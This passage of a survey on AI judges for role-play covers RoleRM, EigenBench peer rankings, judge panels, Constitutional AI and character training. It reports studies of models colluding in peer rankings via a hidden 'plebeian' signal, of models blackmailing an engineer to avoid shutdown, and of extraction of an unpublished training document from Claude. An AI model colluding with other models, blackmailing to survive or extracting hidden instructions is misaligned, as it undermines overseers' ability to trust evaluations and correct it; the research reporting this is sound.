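| CharacterRM | 2024 | 61.1% | 56.3% |

RoleRM is weakest on role consistency, the column closest to role fidelity. The percentages are consistent with RoleRM getting 57 of 71 pairs right and the next-best model 50. With so few pairs, RoleRM's 80.3% has a margin of error of about nine points either way. GPT-5's results ranged from 82% on following instructions to 60% on safety.

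A judge can pick the better of two replies without seeing what was wrong with the other, since a guess is right half the time. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, compared judges' written reasons with human critiques of the same answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave flawed reasons for 26% of its correct choices and Claude 3.7 Sonnet for 34%, such as a minor complaint that overlooked the main fault. A model did the comparing, and the answers were general rather than role-play, so the figures for role-play could differ.

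### Why RoleRM did so much better

RoleRM is a reward model that Ding and colleagues built from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. For about 35,000 conversations, annotators ranked five possible replies to the same prompt from best to worst. The team split the rankings into pairs, about 205,000 after filtering, and trained RoleRM on them with the Bradley-Terry formula. To these pairs they added about 50,000 samples from public role-play collections and about 106,000 general preference pairs.

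When the team trained the model only on neighbours in a ranking (first against second, second against third), it failed to learn reliably, because neighbouring replies often differ very little. Training worked better with pairs that included the best or worst reply, or with all ten pairs. Removing the judgments that annotators disagreed about helped further.

Some of RoleRM's lead comes from how closely its training resembled the test. Part of its training data came from the same four public collections as the test items, although the team kept the two sets of items separate. The annotators who ranked replies for training also used the seven criteria that defined the test. The better replies in the test started as human writing from books and scripts, which DeepSeek-V3.1 rephrased to resemble model output. If the training pairs from those collections had a similar origin, RoleRM may have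 gained a further advantage by learning to spot traces of the rephrasing.

The 88% figure measures agreement with one team's standards. Such a result would be useful to a developer who wants a judge that applies its own annotators' standards, but RoleRM's lead would probably shrink on pairs that another team had collected and labelled.

CharacterRM's results support this guess. It belongs to CharacterEval, a Chinese test. The survey *Role-Playing Agents Driven by Large Language Models* (2026) says the test has 1,785 conversations and 77 characters from novels and scripts. CharacterRM also learned from human annotations, and CharacterEval is one of RoleRMBench's four sources, yet CharacterRM got only about 40 of the 71 role-consistency pairs right, little better than chance. Language may explain part of this, since two of the other sources are in English. Researchers still use CharacterRM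 for CharacterEval itself, as in *Improving General Role-Playing Agents via Psychology-Grounded Reasoning and Role-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026).

RoleRM replaces human raters in the sense that it can score any number of replies without further human work. But it learned its standards from tens of thousands of human rankings, and general models without such training did far worse. A developer who wants a judge for a new kind of role, or for users with different tastes, may have to collect rankings again. Even experienced annotators found it hard to rank five replies, so for uncertain cases the team had several experts recheck only the best and the worst.

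### Newer judges and longer conversations

Nobody seems to have published a rerun of *PersonaEval* on models from 2026. Several papers from that year compare newer judges with people, mostly to check the judges used in their own benchmarks. The results depend heavily on what the judge has to decide.

*TRACE Bench* has one of the best results, and it tested long conversations. Its judge, Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B, decided whether the player had met or broken each requirement on a checklist. Seven people then read the full transcripts and judged 600 items themselves, without seeing the judge's verdicts. The judge agreed with their majority on 93% of the items. Players met about 85% of requirements on average. If the same was true of the 600 items, a judge that always answered "met" would have agreed with the majority on roughly 85%, and the actual judge's kappa was about 0.73. The seven people's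 agreement with each other was also 0.73, on a version of kappa for more than two raters.

An overall grade is harder to get right than a yes-or-no answer about one requirement. In the other company's test, which the Kuaishou team re-examined, one conversation of 102 messages had an average judge score of 99.5, although it left out four of the nine points in the role description, including the character's mafia secrets.

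*Persistent Personas?* (2025), a study of roles in extended conversations, reports that its judge's scores, on a scale from 1 to 5, were within one point of a human's on 94% of items and identical on 64%. Agreement within one point is a lenient measure, because two raters who give only 4s and 5s will reach 100% even if they never agree on which replies deserve a 5. One of the paper's authors provided all the human ratings for this check, scoring 50 conversations.

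Newer judges can also agree closely with each other on averages. In *From Facts to Insights*, the average scores of GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro differed by less than 0.04 on every criterion. Judges with similar averages may still disagree on single answers, because differences in opposite directions cancel out. *Collaborative Multi-Agent Scripts Generation for Enhancing Imperfect-Information Reasoning in Murder Mystery Games* (2026) measured agreement among three older judges (DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro) on 100 role-play items and found a kappa of 0.47, which is moderate.

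*EvolvingWorld* (2026), a test in which models play characters in a developing story, used Claude 4.6 Sonnet as its judge. Three annotators compared pairs of stories, and their majority vote generally favoured the models the judge had scored higher. As with RoleLLM, this supports using the judge to rank models more than trusting any single score.

The most recent result, from October, concerns a related skill. *PersEvalBench* (2026) tests whether judges can tell when a reply uses information about a person too much or too little. On a shared set of 100 scenarios, two human annotators each caught 94.4% of the replies that used too little, while the strongest judge caught 63.9%. Judges said that 26.6% of these replies used too much.

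Accuracy can also vary between roles within one test. *LegalWorld* (2026), a simulation of legal cases, compared a model's scores for role consistency with scores given by law students. Their scores were within one point of each other 92.8% of the time for lawyers but only 56.7% of the time for clients. The model marked clients down for showing knowledge of the law, whereas the students tolerated it. The students may have been the less reliable raters, since they are used to legal language and could easily overlook it when a client uses it.

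## Models ranking one another, and how their votes are combined

A ranking made by a single judge reflects that judge's preferences. In PingPong, for example, the ranking of the players changed considerably with the judge. Using several judges makes the result depend less on any one of them, and an easy way to get several is to let the players judge one another. In a peer ranking, the same models write the answers and compare them, and a formula combines their verdicts into one score per model.

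Chang, Piff and colleagues (2025), in *EigenBench*, built a peer ranking for traits that have no agreed measure, such as kindness.

### How EigenBench collects verdicts

EigenBench needs a group of models, a constitution and a set of scenarios. The constitution for "universal kindness" has eight criteria, one of which is to prefer the answer that shows actual caring over the one that performs concern. Most scenarios are questions from the internet forum AskReddit. The group can include the same language model several times with different personas, and each copy keeps its persona when it judges.

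1. Two players receive a scenario and answer it. They don't see the constitution, and nothing in the prompt tells them that another model will judge their answers.
2. A third model, the judge, receives the constitution, the scenario and one of the answers, and writes a reflection on how well the answer fits. It then does the same for the other answer.
3. The judge receives both answers and both reflections, without the players' names. For each criterion, it chooses an answer or declares a tie.
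4. The judge compares the answers again in the opposite order. If it now chooses the other answer, both verdicts become ties.

The software draws the judge at random from the whole group, so a model sometimes judges its own answer without being told so.

Chang and colleagues show one such comparison in conference slides from 2026. The scenario was "How do you think humans will become extinct?" DeepSeek v3 joked that people would trip over their own shoelaces on the way to the apocalypse, while Grok 4 wrote that extinction isn't inevitable. The judge, Claude 4 Sonnet, had to choose the answer with more compassion, generosity and goodwill. It chose Grok's because that answer at least acknowledged human resilience.

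The separate reflections make judges more consistent. When GPT-4.1 Nano had to reflect and choose in a single step, it picked whichever answer came first in 42% of pairs. With separate reflections, this fell to 24%. Chang and colleagues also checked its preferences among sets of three answers, and the share of sets with circular preferences fell from 15% to 5%.

EigenBench measures the traits that players show without having seen the constitution they are judged against. To measure role fidelity, a developer would have to give every player the same role card and base the constitution on it. For Thomas Pender, the lighthouse keeper, one criterion might be "prefer the answer that uses only knowledge a keeper could have in 1890".

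### From verdicts to trust

Chang and colleagues fit the verdicts with the Bradley-Terry-Davidson model, a version of the Bradley-Terry model that allows ties. Each judge i gives each player j a strength s_ij, so judges can disagree about the same player. When judge i compares players j and k, the three possible verdicts have probabilities in these proportions:

- j wins: s_ij
- k wins: s_ik
- tie: λ_i × √(s_ij × s_ik)

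The number λ_i is larger for judges that declare more ties. If the strengths are 4 and 1 and λ_i is 1, wins for the stronger player, wins for the weaker player and ties occur in the ratio 4 to 1 to 2, or 57%, 14% and 29% of the time.

Each strength is calculated from two lists of numbers. A player's "disposition" describes how strongly its answers show each of several aspects of the constitution, and a judge's "lens" describes how much weight the judge gives each aspect. The software multiplies the matching numbers, adds the products and takes the exponential of the sum. If a player's disposition is 2 for warmth and 0 for fairness, a judge with a lens of 0.7 for warmth and 0.1 for fairness gives it a strength of exp(1.4), or about 4. A judge with these weights reversed gives it exp(0.2), or about 1.2. The fitting procedure finds the aspects itself, and people have to guess what each one means.

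In one experiment, Claude 3.5 Haiku took on the personas of 20 historical figures, and all 20 judged each other's kindness. The Martin Luther King persona ranked as the kindest, and the Lenin and Nietzsche personas as the least kind. The personas' ways of judging ranged from those of secular figures, such as Richard Feynman and Lenin, to that of Pope Francis. A persona therefore changes both how a model answers and how it interprets a constitution.

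The next step turns the strengths into a trust matrix T, with one row for each judge and one column for each player. The entry T_ij is the probability that judge i would pick player j's answer as the best if it saw the answers of all the models at once, choosing at random if two tied for best. It is proportional to

s_ij + (λ_i / 2) × the sum of √(s_ij × s_ik) over all other players k

and each row adds up to 1. The final scores t then have to satisfy the equation

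t = tT, or t_j = t_1 T_1j + t_2 T_2j + … + t_N T_Nj

A model's score is the average of the trust that all the judges place in it, weighted by each judge's own score. Although the scores depend on one another, the equation has exactly one solution in which they add up to 1. The EigenTrust algorithm, published in 2003 for rating members of file-sharing networks, finds this solution by starting with equal weights, computing the scores, and using them as the new weights until they stop changing. Google's PageRank similarly gives more weight to links from important web pages.

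Chang and colleagues also describe the scores as the result of rotating the job of judge among the models. The model whose answer the current judge rates highest becomes the next judge, and a model's score is the share of time it spends as judge in the long run.

### An example with three models

Suppose that models A, B and C produce this trust matrix:

| Judge | Trust in A | Trust in B | Trust in C |
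|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

With equal weights, the scores are the column averages: 0.367 for A, 0.333 for B and 0.300 for C. These scores become the weights for the next round, so A's votes count for more than C's. A's score rises to 0.367 × 0.5 + 0.333 × 0.4 + 0.300 × 0.2, or 0.377, and C's falls to 0.290. After a few more rounds, the scores settle at about 0.381, 0.333 and 0.286.

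EigenBench converts these trust scores to Elo ratings with the formula 1500 + 400 × log10(N × t_j), where N is the number of models and t_j is model j's trust score. A gets 1523, B gets 1500 and C gets 1473. A 400-point lead here means ten times the trust score, rather than the ten-to-one odds of winning it means on the usual Elo scale. With a plain average, A would get 1517 and C 1482, so the weighting widened the gap between them from 35 points to 50 without changing the order.

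The trust each model assigns to itself matters more here. If the developer deletes those values and rescales each row to add up to 1, the scores become 0.357 for A, 0.375 for B and 0.268 for C, which puts B in first place.

Because the scores are shares of a total, adding or removing a model can change the ratings of all the others. ValueArena (2026), a public leaderboard that uses the EigenBench procedure, sets its ratings relative to a fixed anchor to make them comparable across constitutions.

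### Whether better players are better judges

Giving high-scoring models more weight makes sense only if they judge better. Chang and colleagues call this a key premise of their method, and their slides describe the "key insight" as kinder models being better judges of kindness. But they acknowledge in a footnote that whether the premise holds probably depends on the trait. They expect it to hold for kindness, but say that plainspoken models may not be better at judging plainspokenness.

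For many roles, there is even less reason to believe that a model that plays the role badly will also judge it badly. A model may play a gruff lighthouse keeper badly because its training has made it polite, but still recognise gruffness in another model's writing.

Raad, Morssy and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence in *UDHRBench*, although they weren't testing EigenBench. They asked four chatbots 1,124 questions designed to bring out conflicts with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Experts labelled the answers, and four models from the same families then judged them. The table compares how often each family's chatbot gave answers that violated the declaration with how well that family's judge recognised violations.

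| Family | Answers that violated the declaration | Violations its judge recognised | Correct verdicts overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fanar (Qatar) | 10.2% | 25.7% | 85.1% |
| ChatGPT | 11.2% | 89.8% | 89.2% |
| Gemini | 35.8% | 82.0% | 88.3% |
| Grok | 42.1% | 79.1% | 88.6% |

ChatGPT fits the premise, because it both answered and judged well, but Grok and Fanar don't. Grok's answers violated the declaration most often, yet its judge was nearly as accurate as ChatGPT's. Fanar's answers violated it least often, partly because a safety filter blocked many of them, but its judge missed three-quarters of the violations. Fanar's judge was lenient with every chatbot, which would do less harm in EigenBench, where the judge has to compare two answers. Four families are too few to settle the matter, and the judges weren't always the same versions as the chatbots, but the results show that how well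 a model follows a standard doesn't always match how well it judges by it.

The premise has had little influence on EigenBench's results because the scores have been close. In the kindness ranking of eight models from 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro came first with 1551 points and Llama 4 Maverick last with 1435, so Gemini's votes counted only about twice as much as Llama's.

### Personas, self-ratings and the choice of questions

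Chang and colleagues tested five language models, each without a persona and with a short instruction to adopt a utilitarian, Taoist, empathetic or corporate one. They had all 25 combinations judge each other's kindness. They attribute 79% of the variance in the scores to the persona and 21% to the underlying model.

These percentages depend on which personas the researchers chose. If all five had been patient tutors, the personas would have differed less and the model's share would probably have been larger. The calculation also counts all the variation within a single model as an effect of the persona, including cases where a persona works better on one model than another.

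Asking models about their own character gives very different results. The eight models in the kindness ranking also rated themselves from 1 to 7 on the same criteria. Grok 4 gave itself a perfect 7 but came sixth in the peer ranking. Claude 4 Sonnet gave itself the lowest rating, 6.13, and came third. On a constitution for conservatism, Claude again rated itself lowest, at 4.80, and its peers put it second. Such self-ratings may reflect how modest a model is as much as how kind or conservative it is. (EigenBench can also check whether character training has worked, as a later section explains.)

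The ranking also depends on the scenarios. Five models judged for kindness on the AskReddit questions finished in the order Gemini, Claude, GPT-4.1, Grok, DeepSeek. On prompts that volunteers wrote for an AI assistant, the order was Gemini, Grok, Claude, DeepSeek, GPT-4.1. Kendall's tau between these two rankings is only 0.4, although Chang and colleagues call the scores relatively consistent. The wording of the constitution mattered less. When five models each wrote their own version of the conservatism constitution from the same ten principles, no model's rating had a standard deviation above 16 points, and no version favoured the model that wrote it.

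### Comparing EigenBench with people and with known answers

To compare the models' judgments with human ones, seven people, including some of the paper's authors, judged the eight models' answers on the kindness criteria. Each person covered about 50 scenarios and gave about 400 verdicts. Chang and colleagues converted each person's verdicts into trust scores for the eight models and did the same for each model judge. They measured the distance between two judges as the sum of the absolute differences between their scores, which can be at most 2.

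The average distance was 0.3133 between two people and 0.3130 between a person and a model. The paper concludes that model judgments are about as close to human judgments as human judgments are to one another.

The figure for people is too low, though, because the average includes each person's distance from themselves, which is zero. Without those seven zeros it is about 0.366, so the models were closer to people than people were to each other. This is less impressive than it sounds, because each person's scores rest on only about 400 verdicts, and chance alone pushes such scores apart. A judge with middling opinions will also be closer to most people than they are to each other. A better test would check whether the real judges came closer to people than a judge that gives all eight models the same score.

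Another test used questions with known answers. Fifteen models answered GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology, then judged each other's choices without an answer key. The ranking from these judgments had a tau of about 0.77 with the ranking by actual accuracy, meaning that 12 of the 105 pairs of models were in the wrong order.

Nearly all the ranking errors were among the better models. The procedure put the six weakest models in the right order except for one swap. Among the top nine, 11 of the 36 pairs were in the wrong order, which gives a tau of only 0.39. Grok 3 Mini, the most accurate model, came third, and Kimi K2, the third most accurate, came eighth. A developer choosing between strong models would learn little from such a ranking.

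The GPQA result is also weak evidence about how well models judge roles. Models that know the answer to a science question agree on it, so their agreement is a sign of knowledge. But models may agree that an answer is kind or in character only because they have similar tastes.

### Models that vote for their own kind

A group of models could cheat in a peer ranking by putting a secret signal in their answers and voting for any answer that contains it. Biologists call a similar arrangement the greenbeard effect, after an imagined gene that gives each carrier a green beard and makes them help others who have one.

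Chang and colleagues tested this with GPT-4.1 Mini. They started with three ordinary personas and added up to five "greenbeards", personas told to use the word "plebeian" in every answer and to prefer answers containing it. The greenbeards' ratings rose quickly as their number grew. The ordinary personas' ratings stayed much the same relative to each other, even when they were in the minority. The greenbeards didn't always follow their instructions, and the researchers expect that greenbeards with a more forceful prompt would dominate the ranking once they were a majority.

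EigenTrust can make such cheating more effective than a plain average would. Suppose two of five models collude and each gives 90% of its trust to the pair, while the three honest models give the pair its fair share of 40%. The pair gets 60% of the total score with a plain average but 80% with EigenTrust, because a higher score gives the pair's votes more weight, which raises its score again.

Judges that unintentionally favour answers written in their own style have an effect similar to deliberate cheating. A later section covers how researchers measure this self-preference.

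### Other peer rankings

In *LLMs Judge Themselves*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025) had six models from OpenAI and Anthropic rank all six anonymized answers to each question, including their own. They compared several ways of combining the rankings, and the Kemeny-Young method worked best overall. For every possible order of the models, it counts the pairs that each judge ranked the other way round, then chooses the order with the lowest total. If two judges rank three models A, B, C and a third ranks them C, A, B, the winning order is A, B, C, which differs from the third judge's ranking on two pairs and matches the other two rankings. Every judge has the same weight, so the method doesn't assume that better players are better judges.

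On a set of general questions, the combined ranking for each question had an average correlation of 0.37 with the human ranking from Chatbot Arena, compared with 0.31 for the best single judge. Low correlations are expected here because the human ranking describes the models in general, and a good model can still write the worst answer to a particular question. When Gao and colleagues averaged the results across a set of creative writing prompts, tau rose to 0.867, which means only one of the 15 pairs was out of order. Having each judge rank only three of the six answers gave very similar results, which matters for larger groups.

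Some researchers use peer scores directly in training. In *Multi-LLM Collaborative Alignment via Stackelberg Games* (2026), two models answer the same prompt and all the others score both answers from 1 to 10. Each judge's score is weighted by its reputation. If judges with reputations of 1,200, 1,000 and 800 score an answer 8, 7 and 4, the weighted average is 6.6, compared with a plain average of 6.3. A model's reputation rises when it wins a contest and falls when it loses, so this scheme also assumes that models that answer well judge well. Unlike in EigenBench, the two competitors can't vote on their own contest.

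*Improving Large Vision and Language Models by Learning from a Panel* (2025) describes a scheme in which models that answer questions about images grade each other's answers on scales from 1 to 5. The software converts the total into a reward between 0 and 1. The models have no reference answers when grading and rely on their own knowledge.

### When a panel beats a single judge

All these schemes assume that several judges are better than one. Suppose three judges each give the right verdict 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. All three are right in 51.2% of cases (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) and exactly two are right in 38.4% (3 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2), so the majority is right 89.6% of the time. But if the judges always make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 80% of the time, and the developer has paid for two extra judges without improving accuracy. For example, if all three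 overlook Pender's wireless set, they will all prefer the wrong reply.

Real judges fall between these extremes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven companies on 1,000 items in which the judge had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer was the one that most of 100 people had chosen. To express how much the judges' errors overlapped, Kohli used a formula from survey statistics:

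effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. If φ is 0, every judge counts fully, and if φ is 1, the panel counts as one judge. Kohli found a φ of 0.391, so the nine judges counted as about 2.2 independent ones. With the same φ, even an unlimited number of judges would count as no more than 2.6.

The majority vote of the nine-judge panel was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single judge, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, was right on 71.8%. Kohli calculates that nine independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, while independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. When the panel was unanimous, its verdict was wrong 9.1% of the time.

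Choosing judges from different companies didn't solve the problem. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the most similar errors of any pair. Giving more accurate judges more weight raised the panel's score only to 72.2%, even though Kohli set the weights using the correct answers, which EigenTrust doesn't have.

The panel still did better than its average member, which was right about 67.5% of the time. A developer who doesn't know which judge is best and has no human labels to find out is therefore safer with a panel than with a judge picked at random. Five judges provided 90% of the benefit of nine. Kohli's items were short classification tasks and pairs of general answers, so it is unknown how much judges' errors overlap in role-play.

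### Agreement among models and agreement with people

Developers often take agreement between AI judges as a sign that their verdicts are right. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, June 2026) tested this with 42 judges and 170,890 judgments of answers in Indian languages. For the 1,182 answers scored by three people and five of the judges, the table gives the average correlation between two people, between two judges, and between a person and a judge.

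| Criterion | Two people | Two models | A model and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.474 | 0.530 | 0.418 |
| Acceptable language | 0.357 | 0.356 | 0.207 |
| Invented facts | 0.364 | 0.349 | 0.239 |

Task quality meant meeting requirements that a rater could check. On this criterion, agreement between models and people was 88% of the level of agreement among people. On the other two criteria, which the researchers class as subjective, it was only 58% and 66% of that level. The models agreed with each other on those two criteria about as well as people did, so they shared a standard that was different from the one people used.

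The gap was larger on a set of answers to health questions. When judges chose the better of two answers, their agreement (kappa) was 0.445 with each other but only 0.128 with people. The dataset doesn't record which person gave which label, so nobody can tell how well the people agreed with each other.

Mukherjee and colleagues also averaged the scores of two to five judges and estimated what an unlimited number of similar judges would achieve. They report the results as angles, and the cosine of each angle is a correlation. The converted figures below are approximate correlations with the average score of two people. They are higher than those in the previous table because an average of two people's scores is less noisy than one person's score.

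| Criterion | One model | Unlimited models (estimate) | One other person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| Acceptable language | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Invented facts | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.44 |

Two judges were enough to match one person on task quality. No number of judges would fully match one person on the subjective criteria, although the remaining gap for invented facts is tiny. Averaging judges' scores helps, but these comparisons are with only one person, and averaging would also improve a group of people's ratings. Role fidelity is probably more like the subjective criteria, except where a checklist turns it into specific requirements.

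EigenTrust can't correct a preference that all the models share, because each judge's weight depends only on how other models score its answers. If every judge favors ornate speech, the most ornate players get the highest scores and the most influence. Chang and colleagues describe a variant in which people hold a fixed share of the voting weight. In the example with models A, B and C, suppose people hold a quarter of the weight and give scores of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The combined scores become 0.321, 0.324 and 0.355, which moves C from last place to first.

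## Training a character from a model's own rankings

Developers can use peer rankings to see which model best fits a constitution. They can also use rankings as training data, including a model's rankings of its own answers. Anthropic trained an assistant this way in 2022 to make it less harmful, and later used a similar method to give its models a character.

### Constitutional AI

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, set out to train a harmless assistant without asking people which answers were harmful. They began with a model trained on human feedback to be helpful, but not to avoid harm. Their constitution was a set of 16 short principles they chose in a "fairly ad hoc" way.

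In the first stage, the model corrects its own answers:

1. The model answers a prompt designed to provoke a harmful reply, such as a request for help with hacking into a neighbour's wifi.
2. It receives a randomly chosen principle and writes a critique of its answer. In this example, the critique was that hacking invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal.
3. It rewrites the answer to deal with the critique.
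4. It repeats the critique and the rewriting with newly drawn principles, until there are four revisions.
5. The researchers fine-tune a model on the revised answers, mixed with helpful answers to ordinary prompts.

The critiques were often inaccurate or exaggerated, but the revised answers were still generally less harmful. Large models did almost as well when they revised their answers without critiquing them first.

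In the second stage, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to each prompt, and a judge chooses between them under a written principle. One principle asks for the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give. The label is the probability the judge assigns to each answer, as in Lee and colleagues' later work on summaries. When the judge reasoned in writing first, it put nearly all its probability on one answer, so Bai and colleagues limited these labels to between 40% and 60%. Without the limit, the fine-tuned model learned to give more extreme answers.

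Anthropic then used the labels to train a preference model, its name for a reward model, and applied reinforcement learning as in RLHF. People still made about 43% of the comparisons that the preference model was trained on. They made 135,296 comparisons for helpfulness, and a model made 182,831 for harmlessness.

Crowdworkers found the resulting assistant less harmful than one trained on human labels for harm. But the comparison gave the AI labels an advantage. The people who supplied the older human labels had often rewarded evasive answers, such as a flat refusal to discuss a topic, so the assistant trained on those labels learned to be evasive. The crowdworkers in the final comparison were told to prefer answers that engaged with the question.

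Too much training also made the assistant overly harsh with some users and led it to add stock phrases, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", to most of its replies to provocative prompts. Bai and colleagues rewrote some principles to discourage accusatory answers, which seemed to help.

### Anthropic's character training

Claude 3, released in 2024, was the first Anthropic model to go through character training. Anthropic's *Claude's Character* (2024) describes the method, which starts from a list of traits written mostly as first-person sentences. One trait is a commitment to telling people the truth instead of what they want to hear.

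1. Claude writes messages that a user might send and that are relevant to a trait.
2. Claude sees the traits and writes several answers to each message that fit them.
3. Claude ranks its answers by how well they fit.
4. Anthropic trains a preference model on the rankings and uses it to train Claude.

Suppose Claude writes a user message asking whether a 900-page first novel is ready to send to publishers. One answer might praise the user's ambition and mention the length in passing. Another might say plainly that few publishers would take a first novel that long, and suggest what to cut. The second answer should rank higher on the trait about telling the truth.

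Claude can see the traits when it writes, so most of its answers should fit them to some degree. The ranking then has to separate a good fit from a slightly better one, and the personality test by Li, Wei and colleagues showed that model judges are much worse at fine distinctions than at obvious ones.

Anthropic writes that this process can teach Claude its traits "without the need for human interaction or feedback". But on the same page it calls building and adjusting the traits "a relatively hands-on process", in which researchers closely check how each trait changes the model's behaviour. The statements are compatible if "feedback" means labels on individual answers. Amanda Askell, who worked on the traits at Anthropic, described the method more narrowly in an interview that Lambert quotes in *An Introduction to Character Training*, calling it Constitutional AI "without any human data".

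People gave plenty of feedback in the ordinary sense of the word. A researcher who reads Claude's answers and then rewords a trait has reacted to those answers, even though no label records it. The method replaced the people who compare answers, but not the people who decide what the character should be and whether the training has worked. Anthropic's account shows that a leading company used the method in a real product. It doesn't show how well the method works, because it contains no figures on how closely Claude's rankings matched human ones or how much the training changed Claude's behaviour.

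### What Anthropic has published since

According to Lambert, little about character training at the leading laboratories was public by mid-2026. In late 2025 a researcher extracted long passages of an unannounced document from a Claude model. This "soul document" described who Claude should be and why. Anthropic confirmed that it had used the document in supervised training, which uses example text instead of rankings. Claude's constitution of January 2026 is also a long prose document, unlike the list of principles from 2022.

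In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) explain some of Anthropic's newer methods. They tested models in fictional situations where they could act unethically for their own ends, such as by blackmailing an engineer who was about to shut them down. These tests measure ethical conduct rather than personality, but the training aims at the character described in Claude's constitution.

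One method trains the model on documents about the constitution and stories about AI systems that behave well. With a large set of these, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. Another method uses conversations in which a user asks for advice on an ethical dilemma. Claude drafts a reply, rereads it alongside the relevant part of the constitution, and revises it to fit better. Models trained on the revised replies misbehaved in about 1% of tests, compared with 19% for models trained on the drafts. This closely resembles the revision stage of Constitutional AI, so a model's feedback still shapes the training, but through edits to an answer rather than a score.

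Scores were less effective in work by Kutasov and colleagues, who collected about 10,000 examples of Claude facing dilemmas similar to those in the tests and used a model judge to keep only those in which it behaved properly. Training on these examples reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. Selecting examples by the score of Anthropic's preference model worked even worse. The researchers think the preference model was poor at recognising good behaviour in these situations. A preference model's scores may be unreliable in situations unlike those it was trained on.

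It isn't publicly clear whether Claude still ranks its own answers as it did in 2024.

### Open Character Training

Academic researchers had no working version of character training to study until November 2025, when Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues released one in *Open Character Training*, with its code, data and trained models. They trained 11 personas, including a humorous, a poetic, a loving and a deliberately malicious one, into three small open models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B. Each persona has a constitution of about ten first-person sentences.

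The first stage of training uses preference pairs. A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, acts as the teacher, receiving the constitution and answering each prompt in the role. The student, the model being trained, answers the same prompt without seeing the constitution. The researchers label the teacher's answer as the better one and train the student on the pairs with DPO.

The label at this step depends only on which model wrote the answer, so no model ranks anything. This avoids a judge's errors, but the teacher's answer counts as the better one even when the teacher slips out of the role. The student may also pick up the teacher's general style along with the persona, because the two answers come from different models. In Anthropic's method, Claude writes all the answers, and the rankings can teach finer distinctions if they are accurate enough.

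In the second stage, the partly trained student writes about itself. It answers ten prompts, including one for a long Wikipedia-style biography of itself, 1,000 times each. It also holds 2,000 conversations with a copy of itself. The researchers then fine-tune it on all 12,000 texts to add details of character that the constitution leaves out. In one biography, the nonchalant version of Llama wrote that its name was short for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI".

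### Testing the trained characters

Maiya and colleagues inferred each model's personality from its answers, because models' descriptions of their own personalities are unreliable. They gave each model a choice of two traits, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", and told it to adopt one without revealing which. The model then answered a real user's question, and a judge decided which trait the answer showed. The researchers used 25,000 such judgments to calculate an Elo rating for each of about 150 traits.

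Before training, the three models had rather different preferences. Qwen was more methodical and formal, for example, while Gemma was more excitable. Training on the loving constitution raised the average rank correlation between their trait ratings from 0.44 to 0.87, so three models from different companies now had much the same character.

The judge in this test was GLM 4.5 Air, which had also been the teacher. It may be particularly good at recognising traits in answers that imitate its own, and people might see less similarity between the three models. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge that using model judges may introduce bias and circularity, and they recommend checks by human raters and other judges.

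Chang and colleagues provided one check with other judges. They used EigenBench, their peer ranking, to score six models on the loving constitution:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B with the constitution in its prompt | 1579 |
| Llama 3.1 8B after character training | 1573 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1468 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1447 |
| Mistral 7B | 1434 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1426 |

Training moved Llama from last place to second, but putting the constitution in the prompt worked just as well. Because of their high scores, the two loving versions of Llama held about 52% of the voting weight. They may be better judges of a loving character, which is the assumption behind EigenBench's weighting, or they may just prefer answers written in their own style.

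Training has a clearer advantage over prompting when something pushes the model out of its role. Maiya and colleagues told the models to drop any role-play and answer naturally. Models given a persona only through a prompt often went back to sounding like a standard assistant, while the trained models mostly kept their persona.

In a harder test, an untrained model answered the first question in its usual style, and the trained model continued the conversation. A small classifier trained to recognise the 11 personas then predicted the persona from the continuation. The table gives the classifier's F1 score, a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect.

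| Model | Preference pairs only | Preference pairs and self-written texts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.84 | 0.95 |

The self-written texts therefore helped the models return to their role. A persona that is easy to recognise isn't necessarily well played, since a caricature would also be easy to recognise. The researchers also had GLM 4.5 Air compare answers for coherence, and it chose the trained models over the prompted ones in 89% of cases for Llama and 93% for Qwen. For Gemma the figure was 57%, which the margin of error makes hard to distinguish from a tie.

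### Using a judge's score as the reward

In Anthropic's 2024 method, a preference model is trained on the rankings and then scores the player's new answers. Developers of role-playing models often skip the preference model and reward the player directly for each reply. The reward may come from a judge or from a comparison with a known good answer.

The simplest version checks for keywords. If the expected word for Thomas Pender, the lighthouse keeper, is "bell", any reply containing it gets the reward, including "I never had any use for a bell". *Understanding Generalization in Role-Playing Models via Information Theory* (Li, Lang and colleagues, 2025) used a more flexible comparison for one of its models. A separate model computes the probabilities of the new reply and a reference reply, and the reward is the first divided by the second, capped at 1. A reply half as probable as the reference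 earns 0.5. This still penalises good but unusual replies, and role-play allows many good replies to the same message.

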